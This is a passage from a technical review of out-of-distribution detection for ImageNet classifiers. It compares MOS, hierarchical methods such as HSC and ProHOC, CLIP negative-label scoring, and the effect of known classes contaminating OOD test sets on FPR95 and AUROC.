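| 3 | 41.56% | 53.33% | 68.45% |
| 6 | 41.56% | 65.82% | 65.55% |
| 8 | 39.97% | 58.81% | 68.27% |
| 36 | 42.33% | 66.98% | 66.96% |
| 85 | 55.90% | 64.54% | 71.16% |
| 225 | 67.84% | 71.53% | 75.90% |
| 416 | 75.53% | 71.14% | 78.91% |
| 642 | 79.57% | 75.96% | 80.16% |
| 789 | 81.42% | 78.48% | 80.94% |

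When the taxonomy defines the groups, the average FPR95 is about the same for anything from 3 to 36 groups, but the best number in that range depends on the images. With 36 groups, MOS has a lower FPR95 on Textures than KL Matching (45.55% against 49.70%), but its FPR95 on iNaturalist is more than twice as high as with eight groups. Average AUROC is slightly higher with 36 groups than with eight (90.64% against 90.11%).

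Clusters are less reliable. With six or 36 of them, MOS did no better than with random groups. The results don't vary regularly with the number of clusters, so they probably depend on where k-means draws its boundaries. With 920 animal and artifact classes, k-means may use most of its clusters to subdivide those and put the few landscape classes in with something else. Two and three clusters did best, at 53.11% and 53.33%, only about a point better than KL Matching. Without OOD images for comparison, nobody would know to choose two clusters rather than six.

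Above 36 groups, the taxonomy's results get worse quickly, and with 789 groups all three kinds of grouping are worse than MSP. At that point most groups contain a single class, so it hardly matters how the classes were grouped. The decline is probably due mainly to the two problems of small groups from the previous section, which affect every kind of grouping. Each group has too few images of its own, and more groups mean more chances for a mistaken acceptance. Huang and Li suspect that groups from further down the WordNet tree are too unequal in size. This may explain why clusters overtake the taxonomy from 416 groups on, but it can't be the main cause of the decline, because random groups are as equal in size as possible and also get worse, from 66.96% with 36 groups to 80.94% with 789.

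### The OpenOOD retest

Most later comparisons cover only post-hoc detectors and so leave MOS out. The eleven methods that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested don't include it, for example. Zhang and colleagues did include it in OpenOOD v1.5, and their results are much less favourable. The retest is not fully independent, because Yixuan Li is an author of both papers, but that would hardly bias it against MOS. These are the AUROCs and classification accuracies:

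| ID dataset | Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 95.06% |
| | MOS | 71.45% | 76.41% | 94.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.27% | 77.76% | 77.25% |
| | MOS | 80.40% | 80.17% | 76.98% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 83.34% | 90.13% | 86.37% |
| | MOS | 69.84% | 80.46% | 85.60% |
| ImageNet-1K | MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | 76.18% |
| | MOS | 72.85% | 82.75% | 72.81% |

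On ImageNet-1K, the dataset it was designed for, MOS was worse than both MSP and KL Matching on near- and far-OOD images. KL Matching's AUROC was 76.64% on near-OOD images and 87.60% on far-OOD ones. Among the seven methods that change the training and have ImageNet-1K results, MOS had the lowest far-OOD AUROC. In the original test, MOS had done better than MSP, with an average AUROC of 90.11% against 79.29%.

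MOS did better than MSP only on CIFAR-100. Its far-OOD lead of 2.4 points is twice the standard deviation of its three runs, but its near-OOD lead is too small to be meaningful. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of equal size, which would suit MOS, but Zhang and colleagues describe the method only as a classifier with a two-level hierarchy and don't list their groups. On CIFAR-10, MOS's results varied a lot between runs, but the standard deviation of 5.9 points for far-OOD images is still small compared with the 14 points by which MOS trailed MSP.

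### Why the retest differs

The choice of test images explains part of the gap on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues used no landscape collections, which left out two of the three sets on which MOS had been best. Their far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a subset of Open Images. Their near-OOD images come from NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K categories. Both near-OOD sets are hard for every detector, and MOS is weakest at detecting unknown members of a known group.

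But the choice of images can't explain everything. In the original test, MOS had AUROCs of 98.15% on iNaturalist and 81.23% on Textures. If it had matched these in the retest, its AUROC on OpenImage-O would have to be about 69% to bring the far-OOD average down to 82.75%. That would be lower than its near-OOD average, which is implausible for a set that Zhang and colleagues classed as easier, so MOS probably did worse on iNaturalist and Textures in the retest.

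Zhang and colleagues also trained MOS differently. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of training only the last layer of a BiT network. The accuracy of their MOS classifier ended up 3.4 points below that of the original network, which MSP used without further training. Part of MOS's deficit on ImageNet-1K may therefore come from fine-tuning that damaged the classifier. To isolate the effect of grouping, one would have to compare MOS with an ordinary softmax classifier fine-tuned for the same 30 epochs.

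This explanation doesn't work for ImageNet-200, where the two classifiers differ by less than a point in accuracy but MOS is still 13.5 points behind MSP on near-OOD images and 9.7 behind on far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues trained the ImageNet-200 network for 100 epochs without freezing the backbone, so the features could adapt to the groups. Huang and Li had already noticed that training more layers of the BiT network improved accuracy but sometimes made detection worse. They suspected that the network then fits the training labels too closely and becomes overconfident about OOD images.

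So the original advantage may depend on the BiT features, on freezing them, on the groups, or on all of these together with the test images. Scoring Huang and Li's original classifier on the OpenOOD images would separate the effect of the images from that of the training. The retest is good evidence that MOS doesn't reliably improve on MSP with other networks and images, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

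### Altered images of known classes

MOS did better in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test. For this test, Zhang and colleagues add three kinds of images to the ID set: photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, pictures in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs. A detector should accept all of them because they still show ImageNet-1K classes.

On near-OOD images, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.02% in the standard test to 60.79%. MOS had the smallest drop of any method, from 72.85% to 66.17%, and finished 5.4 points ahead of MSP. A post-hoc detector on a network trained with AugMix scored higher, at 69.66%.

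The group outputs may explain this. A blurred or drawn beagle may no longer be recognisable as a beagle, which lowers its MSP, but it still looks like an animal, so the "others" probability in the animal group can stay low. For the same reason, MOS accepts unknown animals. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether a user is more likely to encounter altered pictures of known animals or clear pictures of unknown ones.

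### Practical costs

Training the new last layer took Huang and Li about eight passes through ImageNet-1K. This takes much less compute than training a network from scratch, but it requires the training data, and the resulting classifier needs testing before it can replace the old one. Adding a class later also affects every group, because images of the new class should become "others" examples in all the groups that don't contain it.

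When the classes don't come from WordNet, someone has to build a taxonomy by deciding which classes belong together. The three-group result shows that moving a few classes can change FPR95 by more than 20 points on some images. K-means removes the need for a taxonomy but loses most of the advantage over KL Matching.

Unequal groups can cause errors that the usual measures don't show. The six superclasses other than animals and artifacts contain about 80 classes, or 8% of the ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images could reject five in eight images from these classes and none from the rest. Classification accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because MOS ignores the "others" outputs when it predicts a class. Huang and Li show that ID images from each superclass have a low average "others" probability in their own group, which makes such an extreme case unlikely. But an average can hide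 a large minority of rejected images, so the rejection rate is worth checking for each group separately.

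## Later uses of class trees and class names

MOS uses the class hierarchy only to decide whether to accept an image. If it rejects the image, the user learns nothing more about it, and if it mistakenly accepts an unknown wolf, the user gets a label such as "beagle". Some later methods place an unknown image in the class tree, for example as a dog of no known breed. Others use the class names, with models that can compare an image with text.

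### PEPR and unknown animals

*Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023) keeps MOS's eight groups and frozen BiT backbone but changes the score. Its method, PEPR, still only accepts or rejects images. A small network on top of the backbone turns each image's features into 256 numbers, from which a group-softmax classifier predicts the class. A second network, the regressor, learns to predict those 256 numbers from the class probabilities alone. Its predictions tend to include a few large positive values when the probabilities resemble those of the training images, and should stay near zero when they don't. The score is the mean square of the positive predictions. An extended version, C-PEPR, adds a small multiple of the mean square of the actual 256 numbers.

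On 14 OOD sets with ImageNet-1K as ID, C-PEPR had a higher average AUROC than MOS (84.2% against 82.4%) but also a higher FPR95 (56.9% against 52.5%). On the four sets from the original MOS paper, its AUROC was 81.2%, well below MOS's 89.6%. The grouping seems to help PEPR, because its average AUROC fell to 78.4% with an ordinary softmax.

The other ten sets show groups of organisms from a collection called Species. They include unknown animals, which the original MOS test lacked. These are some of the results for MSP and MOS:

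| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MOS | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 88.5% | 98.0% | 59.9% | 9.1% |
| Fungi | 73.4% | 93.1% | 87.3% | 27.2% |
| Insects | 72.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| Fish | 78.4% | 72.9% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| Mammals | 77.5% | 66.9% | 75.0% | 81.9% |
| Amphibians | 75.0% | 59.1% | 83.7% | 86.7% |

MOS rejects most unknown plants and fungi, but it accepts more than 80% of the fish, mammals and amphibians. Some Species images contain ImageNet-1K objects, which inflates FPR95, but both detectors scored the same images. The results fit the earlier wolf example.

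### Placing an image in the class tree

MOS had in effect correctly classified these images as animals, but its mistake was to assign them a species as well. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a penny-farthing. The car's software may treat bicycles, scooters and mopeds much alike, so "slow-moving vehicle" would be a more useful answer than "moped" or "unknown".

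In a small example tree, the root splits into "dog", with leaves "beagle" and "whippet", and "cat", with leaves "Persian" and "Siamese". The correct label for a photograph of a beagle is the leaf "beagle". For a poodle, which has no leaf, the correct label is "dog", the deepest node that still applies. To build a test, researchers remove some nodes from a larger tree, along with everything below them. They train only on the remaining leaves and label each image from a removed class with that class's closest remaining ancestor.

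AUROC and FPR95 can't measure the quality of such answers, because they are based on one score per image and not on the label the model chooses. Accuracy measures how often the model picks exactly the right node. Hierarchical distance also measures how bad a mistake is, by counting the edges between the model's answer and the right node. For the poodle, "dog" has a distance of 0, "beagle" 1, "cat" 2 and "Persian" 3.

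### A softmax at every node

Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 with a separate softmax at each internal node, which divides probability among that node's children. The probability of a leaf $k$ is the product along the path from the root:

$$P(k \mid x) = \prod_{a \,\in\, \text{path to } k} p\big(a \mid \text{parent}(a), x\big)$$

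The training loss adds the cross-entropy for the correct class to a term that pushes the softmax towards equal probabilities at every node that is not an ancestor of that class. For a photograph of a cat, for instance, a node that separates beagles from whippets should give each a probability of 50%. Like MOS, this hierarchical softmax classifier (HSC) uses images of known classes as outliers, but it has no "others" output.

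At test time, HSC finds the most probable leaf and follows the path from the root to that leaf. It stops as soon as the next node falls below a threshold that Linderman and colleagues set using ID images. Suppose the poodle gets 0.95 for dog and, within dogs, 0.55 for beagle. The path probability is 0.95 at "dog" and 0.52 at "beagle", so with a threshold of 0.8 the answer is "dog".

Linderman and colleagues removed 17 classes from a 100-class subset of ImageNet-1K and used their images as OOD data. With a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, HSC placed 73% of the OOD images at the right node and 74% of the ID images at the right leaf. Without a threshold, ID accuracy was about 83%. Most of the lost accuracy came from answers that stopped one node too early. When they set a separate threshold for each node, ID accuracy fell by 8 points while the average distance stayed at 0.40 edges. Some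 right answers became too general, but some answers that had named the wrong dog breed became "dog", which was correct.

The OOD accuracy of 73% comes from a fairly easy test, because 15 of the 17 removed classes belonged to branches near the top of the tree, where the correct answer is a very broad category.

Linderman and colleagues also used HSC as an ordinary detector, with the probability of the best leaf as its score. This time they removed 229 classes from the full ImageNet-1K. The coarse OOD classes come from large branches, so they differ a lot from the training classes, while the fine ones have close relatives among them. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained from scratch, and the figures are AUROCs:

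| Detector | Fine | Medium | Coarse | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.30% | 79.33% | 80.42% | 77.96% |
| ODIN | 76.25% | 79.84% | 81.95% | 79.18% |
| MOS | 74.71% | 74.00% | 87.11% | 77.32% |
| HSC | 72.62% | 79.19% | 82.00% | 77.73% |

HSC was no better than MSP overall at rejecting unknown inputs, so the tree's advantage is that it gives more informative answers. MOS was clearly the best on coarse classes and the worst on medium ones, which again suggests that it detects unknown groups better than unknown members of known groups.

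The best score also depended on the size of the dataset. On the 100-class subset, the best HSC score was the lowest entropy of any softmax along the predicted path. Its AUROC was 94.38%, compared with 93.66% for MOS and 90.25% for MSP. On ImageNet-1K, the same score reached only 62.04%. Linderman and colleagues suspect that their loss gives too little weight to some branches of a deep, uneven tree.

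They also criticise MOS for picking eight groups from WordNet without a systematic procedure. But the choice of tree made little difference in their own tests on the 100-class subset. When they averaged the entropy along the path, a two-level WordNet tree, a deeper one and a binary tree derived from a trained classifier's weights all gave AUROCs between 92.9% and 93.9%.

### ProHOC

ProHOC has no thresholds to choose. It adds an extra child to every internal node for images that belong there but match none of the known children, so the "dog" node has the children "beagle", "whippet" and "unknown dog". Since there are no training images of unknown dogs, Wallin and colleagues estimate the probability of "unknown dog" from how uncertain the model is about the known breeds.

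They train a separate network for each level of the tree. In the example, one learns only to tell dogs from cats, and the other learns to tell the four breeds apart. The upper network can rely on features that all dogs share, so it should classify the poodle as a dog with high confidence, while the lower network should have low confidence in any of the four breeds.

For a node $c$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network for the next level down gives to child $y$. The "unknown" score combines two signs of doubt:

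$$s(c) = H(c) + 1 - \sum_{y \in \text{children}(c)} p(y \mid x)$$

The entropy $H(c)$ is high when the model can't decide between the known children, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The rest of the formula is the probability that the network gives to classes outside $c$. Dividing by the total turns the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{unknown } c \mid c, x) = \frac{s(c)}{s(c) + \sum_{y \in \text{children}(c)} p(y \mid x)}$$

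Suppose the lower network assigns the poodle probabilities of 0.40 for beagle, 0.30 for whippet and 0.30 for the two cats combined. The entropy over the two dog classes is 0.68, so $s$ is 0.68 + 0.30 = 0.98. Given that the animal is a dog, the probability of "unknown dog" is 0.98/1.68 = 0.58, compared with 0.24 for beagle and 0.18 for whippet. Without the entropy, "unknown dog" would get only 0.30, less than beagle's 0.40. If the upper network assigns dog a probability of 0.9, the final probability of "unknown dog" is 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.53.

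ProHOC then chooses the answer with the smallest expected distance, which isn't always the most probable one. If the final probabilities were 0.40 for beagle, 0.35 for whippet and 0.25 for "unknown dog", the answer "beagle" would be off by 0.95 edges on average and "dog" by 0.75, so ProHOC would answer "dog".

Wallin and colleagues tested the method on a subset of ImageNet with 518 known and 80 unknown classes. They had to rearrange its WordNet tree because similar objects were sometimes far apart. A computer keyboard, for instance, was nine edges away from a laptop. The table compares ProHOC with HSC and with a plain classifier that always names a known class. All of them use ResNet-50s, and every class counts equally in the averages:

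| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID distance | OOD distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.82 | 2.12 |
| HSC | 76.8% | 7.8% | 0.77 | 1.78 |
| ProHOC without entropy | 67.8% | 19.2% | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| ProHOC | 62.5% | 30.3% | 0.96 | 1.45 |

ProHOC is much better at placing unknown images but 17 points less accurate on known ones. HSC did poorly on unknown images even though Wallin and colleagues used the test images to choose the thresholds that gave it the lowest combined distance.

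Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common unknown images are. Wallin and colleagues' overall measure gives ID and OOD distances equal weight, and ProHOC does best on it, with 1.21 against 1.28 for HSC and 1.47 for the plain classifier. But if we weight the distances in the table by the share of OOD images, the plain classifier has a shorter average distance than ProHOC when that share is below about 17%. On iNaturalist19, a dataset of species with 721 known classes, ProHOC had the shorter distance for both ID images (0.78 against 0.85) and OOD images (1.10 against 2.23), so its average is shorter at any share of OOD images.

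The extra networks require a lot of computation, because the ImageNet tree is eleven levels deep and needs eleven ResNet-50s. Adding up an ordinary classifier's probabilities within each branch requires less. Wallin and colleagues compared the two methods at the correct level of the tree. The separate networks put 70.1% of the unknown ImageNet images in the right branch, and the sums put 68.5% there. The gap was much larger for aircraft models, at 67.3% against 50.3%.

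ProHOC can also place an image at the root if it belongs nowhere in the tree. On the aircraft dataset, it did this correctly for 78% to 94% of images from three unrelated datasets, but accuracy within the tree fell by about 3 points. The method depends on related classes looking alike. If an unknown class doesn't resemble its siblings, a network trained on those siblings can't be expected to place it correctly. Newer work such as *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) also assigns unknown images to internal nodes.

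### Scoring an image against class names

A class tree has a single place for all unknown dog breeds, but a vision-language model such as CLIP can compare an image with the name of each breed. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how well they match.

MCM (maximum concept matching), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts the similarities $s_c(x)$ to the ID names through a softmax with temperature $\tau$ and takes the largest probability:

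$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

Liang and colleagues point out in the LogitGap paper that the calculation is the same as for MSP. The softmax results in their CLIP test showed that it also has the same weakness with many classes.

NegLabel (2024) adds a list of $M$ negative names, which are names of things outside the ID classes. Its score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the ID names:

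$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{s_c(x)/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{\hat s_m(x)/\tau}}$$

where $\hat s_m(x)$ is the similarity to negative name $m$. Two similar ID names no longer hurt each other, because the score adds them up. The negative names have the same function as the "others" outputs in MOS, but they don't require any training images.

Suppose the ID names are beagle, whippet and tractor, and the temperature is 0.01, the value that Rozumnyi and colleagues use. These are invented similarities for a known beagle and an unknown wolf:

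| Photograph | beagle | whippet | tractor | piano (negative) | wolf (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

At this temperature, a difference of 0.01 in similarity multiplies a term by $e$, or about 2.7. For the wolf photograph, the name "wolf" therefore counts $e^4$, or about 55, times as much as "beagle". The scores are:

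| Photograph | MCM | NegLabel with "piano" | NegLabel with "piano" and "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wolf | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

MCM ranks the wolf above the beagle because the beagle's probability is split between "beagle" and "whippet". NegLabel separates the wolf from the beagle almost perfectly, but only if its list of negative labels contains "wolf". Including "piano" makes no difference, although it is also a correct negative label.

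### Choosing the negative names

NegLabel takes its negatives from WordNet. In the version that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, it starts with 79,403 nouns and adjectives and keeps those least similar to the ID names. Dropping the others reduces the risk of rejecting ID images, since a negative such as "hound" would match many known dogs. But it also tends to remove the names of the unknown objects that are hardest to detect.

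EOE (2024) uses a language model to suggest plausible unknown categories for the given ID classes, and adds a penalty term to the NegLabel score. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives, such as similar species or instruments, and removed any that were ID classes themselves. This left about 19,600 names, which they used with the original NegLabel formula.

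A method can also learn negatives without choosing any words. In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) model the CLIP features of each known class as a Gaussian and draw artificial features from it. They treat the least likely ones as unknown and train negative text prompts to match them. This requires training images, and the artificial unknowns all come from the edges of known classes, so they may not resemble real objects outside those classes.

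### How much the vocabulary matters

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues compared these lists on Fi-ImageNet-1K, their set of mislabelled ImageNet-1K validation images. They ran eight vision-language models, from a small CLIP to SigLIP2-g with 1.9 billion parameters. These are the average FPR95 values over the eight models, with the results for the best one:

| Negative names | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
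|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores for each model) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| WordNet | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| EOE | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Generated relatives of each class | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| WordNet and generated relatives | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| True names of the OOD objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The generated relatives beat WordNet and EOE on every model. With them, seven of the eight models also had an FPR95 below 64.4%, the best result for any post-hoc detector on a supervised classifier. However, these models were trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, which may have included the "unknown" objects.

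A working detector could not use the list of true names, because its 522 names come from annotators who examined the test images. A detector has to reject unknown objects before anyone has identified them. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore treat 13.8% as a lower bound on FPR95, an estimate of how well the same models and formula could do if the list were right. The bound is empirical, since a different list might in principle do even better.

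The result suggests that the models can distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, and that the main difficulty is finding the right names to compare them with. This is less true of the smallest CLIP model, which accepted 33.6% of the images even when given the true names.

The length of the generated list may also explain part of the 45-point gap between it and the true names. The generated list is almost 40 times as long, and each unneeded name is another chance for an ID image to match a negative. Such matches lower the scores of ID images, which in turn lowers the threshold. Asking for more relatives did eventually make results slightly worse, with FPR95 rising from about 59% to 60.9% at an average of 74 names per class. Adding the 522 true names to the generated list would show how much of the gap comes from missing names alone.

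### No list works best everywhere

The generated relatives suit Fi-ImageNet-1K, whose images all resemble known classes. On other test sets, Rozumnyi and colleagues found a different order. These are again average FPR95 values over the eight models. ImageNet-OOD is a hand-checked set of images from other ImageNet-21K classes, and the plants are the iNaturalist images from the original MOS test:

| OOD images | WordNet | Generated relatives | Both | True names |
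|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | not available |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |

On the plants, WordNet had an FPR95 of 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the generated relatives. ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, so a list of relatives probably contains few plants. Over 13 test sets other than Fi-ImageNet-1K, the combined list had the lowest average, 46.8%, but WordNet alone was almost as good at 47.2%.

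EOE's results depend on the kind of OOD classes described in its prompt to the language model. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, a prompt for fine-grained differences gave an FPR95 of 70.2%, while one for near-OOD categories gave 83.4%, worse than MCM's 79.7%. On Places, the near-OOD prompt did better, with 54.4% compared with 66.9% for the fine-grained one. Results also varied between runs with the same prompt. The standard deviation on Fi-ImageNet-1K was 7.8 points for EOE, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 points for the generated relatives.

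Supervised classifiers can still do better when the unknown objects are less similar to the known ones. On NINCO, the eight classifiers in the same study averaged an FPR95 of 27.9% with the best post-hoc detector for each, while the vision-language models averaged 40.7% with the combined list. Negative names also help little when images differ in something other than category. Liang and colleagues note that methods with an external vocabulary are generally limited to semantic shift.

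## How known classes get into test sets of unknown images

FPR95 counts an error whenever a detector accepts an image from the OOD test set, even if the image shows a known class and the detector was right to accept it. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, many test images do show a known class. In 2023 Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected a random sample of about 400 images from each of the commonly used OOD test sets. In three of the sets, more than half of the sampled images contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

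### Why contamination grows with the number of classes

Most photographs show several things, and every class added to the ID set is one more thing that could be among them. Suppose that each class appears in one photograph in a thousand, independently of the others. The share of photographs that show at least one of $C$ classes is then

$$1 - 0.999^{C}$$

If each known class independently appears in 0.1% of photographs, the chance that a photograph contains at least one of them is 1% for 10 classes, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Real classes are neither independent nor equally common. A rare dog breed seldom turns up by accident, while plates, poles and seashores, which are also ImageNet-1K classes, often do. Still, a collection of photographs with almost no known classes for a ten-class classifier can have many for a classifier with a thousand.

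Bitterwolf and colleagues describe two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the test image's label names an ID class or a part of one. Places, for example, has a "hayfield" category, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Its cornfield images show corn, and its lagoons count as seashores or lakeshores, which are also ImageNet-1K classes. In incidental contamination, the label doesn't overlap with any ID class, but the image contains an ID object, such as a plane in a photograph labelled "sky".

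The developers of ViM removed four of the 47 patterns in Textures because they match ImageNet-1K classes: bubbly (bubble), honeycombed (honeycomb), cobwebbed (spider web) and spiralled (spiral). This lowered the share of in-distribution images only from 25.6% to 20.0%, because many of the remaining patterns appear on known objects. For example, the stripes in the "striped" category often belong to a zebra.

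### The audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues left unclear images out of their count. These are the shares of ID images among the rest:

| Test set | How its makers chose the images | ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene categories picked by hand | 59.5% |
| Species | Species picked for not being in ImageNet-21K | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes, by distance in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes, by distance in WordNet | 41.6% |
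| COOD | ImageNet-21K images, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Random ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes from the 2010 ImageNet contest that the 2012 contest dropped | 26.9% |
| Textures | All images of 47 surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Images that human labellers judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
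| iNaturalist plants | Plant species picked by hand | 2.5% |

At these sample sizes, the sampling error is at most about five points in either direction, so it can't explain the large differences between the sets. The two cleanest sets are OpenImage-O and the plant photographs. OpenImage-O is clean because people looked at the images themselves. The plant photographs are probably clean partly because ImageNet-1K has few plant classes and the photographs show little besides the plant.

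### Why filtering by label fails

ImageNet-O contains known classes because researchers relied on labels to remove them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced it as a set of difficult OOD images for ImageNet classifiers. To build it, the researchers deleted the ImageNet-1K classes from the full ImageNet collection and kept images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. They chose this source because its images had been collected in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K, so the two sets should differ in content but not in style. But one image in five still showed an ID object, and the share was higher in the other sets from ImageNet-21K.

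One reason is that different labels can describe the same thing. ImageNet-21K has classes for "analytical balance" and "pickle", while ImageNet-1K has "scale" and "cucumber". Deleting the labels that appear in both lists doesn't remove these overlaps.

Checking the WordNet hierarchy for broader and narrower classes catches some of these overlaps, such as "rainbow lorikeet" under "lorikeet", but the hierarchy has gaps. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, although most of its images show German shepherds, an ImageNet-1K class. "Alley cat" isn't above or below the other cat classes either. Distance in WordNet is also unreliable. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) uses it to build an easy and a hard set, and the easy set turned out to be more contaminated.

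Even a perfect hierarchy would not exclude images that contain incidental objects from ID classes. A photograph of a table knife next to a plate is labeled only "table knife", even though "plate" is an ID class.

A program that could reliably recognise every ID object in difficult images would already have solved the problem being tested. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a clean and challenging test set is impossible without checking the images by hand. Human labels need checking too. Rozumnyi and colleagues found a valid ID object in 197 of 474 images that earlier annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet-1K class.

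### What contamination does to FPR95

Let $c$ be the share of ID images in the test set, $a$ the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $f$ its FPR95 on the images that are really OOD. The benchmark counts both kinds of accepted images as errors, so it measures

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = c \cdot a + (1 - c) \cdot f$$

With the contamination of Places, $c = 0.595$, a set of 1,000 images contains 595 ID images and 405 OOD images. If the detector accepts 95% of the ID images and 20% of the OOD ones, it accepts 565 + 81 = 646 images. The measured FPR95 is then 65%, more than three times the true 20%. A perfect detector, which accepts no OOD images, would still have a measured FPR95 of 57%.

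Contamination also lowers AUROC. If the contaminating images get the same range of scores as ordinary ID images, a detector will rank an ID image above a contaminating one only half the time. A perfect detector would then reach only 0.595 × 50% + 0.405 × 100%, or about 70%.

In practice, $a$ is usually below 0.95. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet-1K validation images, where the labelled object is normally the main subject. In a contaminated test set, the ID object may be small, half hidden or far in the background, so the detector may miss it. A measured FPR95 can therefore be lower than that of the perfect detector above.

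In Huang and Li's original test, MOS accepted 49.54% of the Places images as ID (its FPR95). If 59.5% of the images were in fact ID, MOS accepted at most 83% of those, even if it rejected every OOD image. It must therefore have rejected at least a sixth of the ID images, and these rejections were counted as correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the fungi in the Species collection largely coincide with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom". If most of these images count as mushrooms, a good detector should accept them. MSP would then be closer to correct than MOS in the PEPR paper's comparison, although its FPR95 on fungi was much worse (87.3% versus 27.2%).

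### How a better classifier can lose

A classifier that recognises more ID objects has a higher $a$, and the benchmark penalises it for this. Suppose that a strong detector accepts 90% of the ID images in Places and 20% of the OOD ones, while a weak detector accepts 70% and 30%. The strong one is better in both respects, but it gets the worse result:

| Detector | ID images accepted | True FPR95 | Measured FPR95 |
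|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Weak | 70% | 30% | 54% |

At this level of contamination, each additional percentage point of ID images accepted cancels out an improvement of about 1.5 points in true FPR95.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give examples with a ViT and a weaker ResNet-50, which both accept images with an MSP of at least 38%. One image shows an empty desert road with a pole, and "pole" is an ID class. The ViT recognises the pole with high confidence and accepts the image, which counts as a false positive. The ResNet-50 has low confidence in every class, so it rejects the image, and this counts as a success.

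The effect could grow as classifiers improve. An ID object that today's models fail to recognize does little harm to their results, but a future model that recognizes it will appear to be wrong.

### Results before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues also calculated FPR95 on the same samples after removing the ID and unclear images. These are the results for a ViT with 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K:

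| Test set | MSP, all images | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, all images | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 35.2% | 36.1% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| iNaturalist plants | 15.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Cleaning made a large difference on the two heavily contaminated sets and hardly any on OpenImage-O. On Places, MSP and Mahalanobis performed almost equally well before cleaning, but Mahalanobis was 8 points better afterward. On Species, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis fell by two thirds, and more than 85% of its apparent errors were images that contained an ID object.

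Solving the formula for $a$ gives an estimate of the share of ID images each detector accepted. On Species, this is about 85% for MSP and 75% for Mahalanobis, and on Places it is about 73% for MSP and 76% for Mahalanobis. All four are well below 95%, as expected when known objects are often hard to see.

The Species figures also show that contamination can raise a detector's measured lead in one way and lower it in another. Before cleaning, Mahalanobis led MSP by about 17 points. About 6 of these came from wrongly rejecting more of the ID images. The other 11 came from the OOD images, where Mahalanobis led by 24 points, but those images made up only 43% of the sample.

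Even low contamination matters when a detector makes few errors. On the plant images, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 2.0% of the sample, or eight images. Only two of those eight remained after the ID images were removed. A set with 2.5% ID images can be used to compare detectors with FPR95 values of 15% and 30%, but not detectors with values of 2% and 1%.

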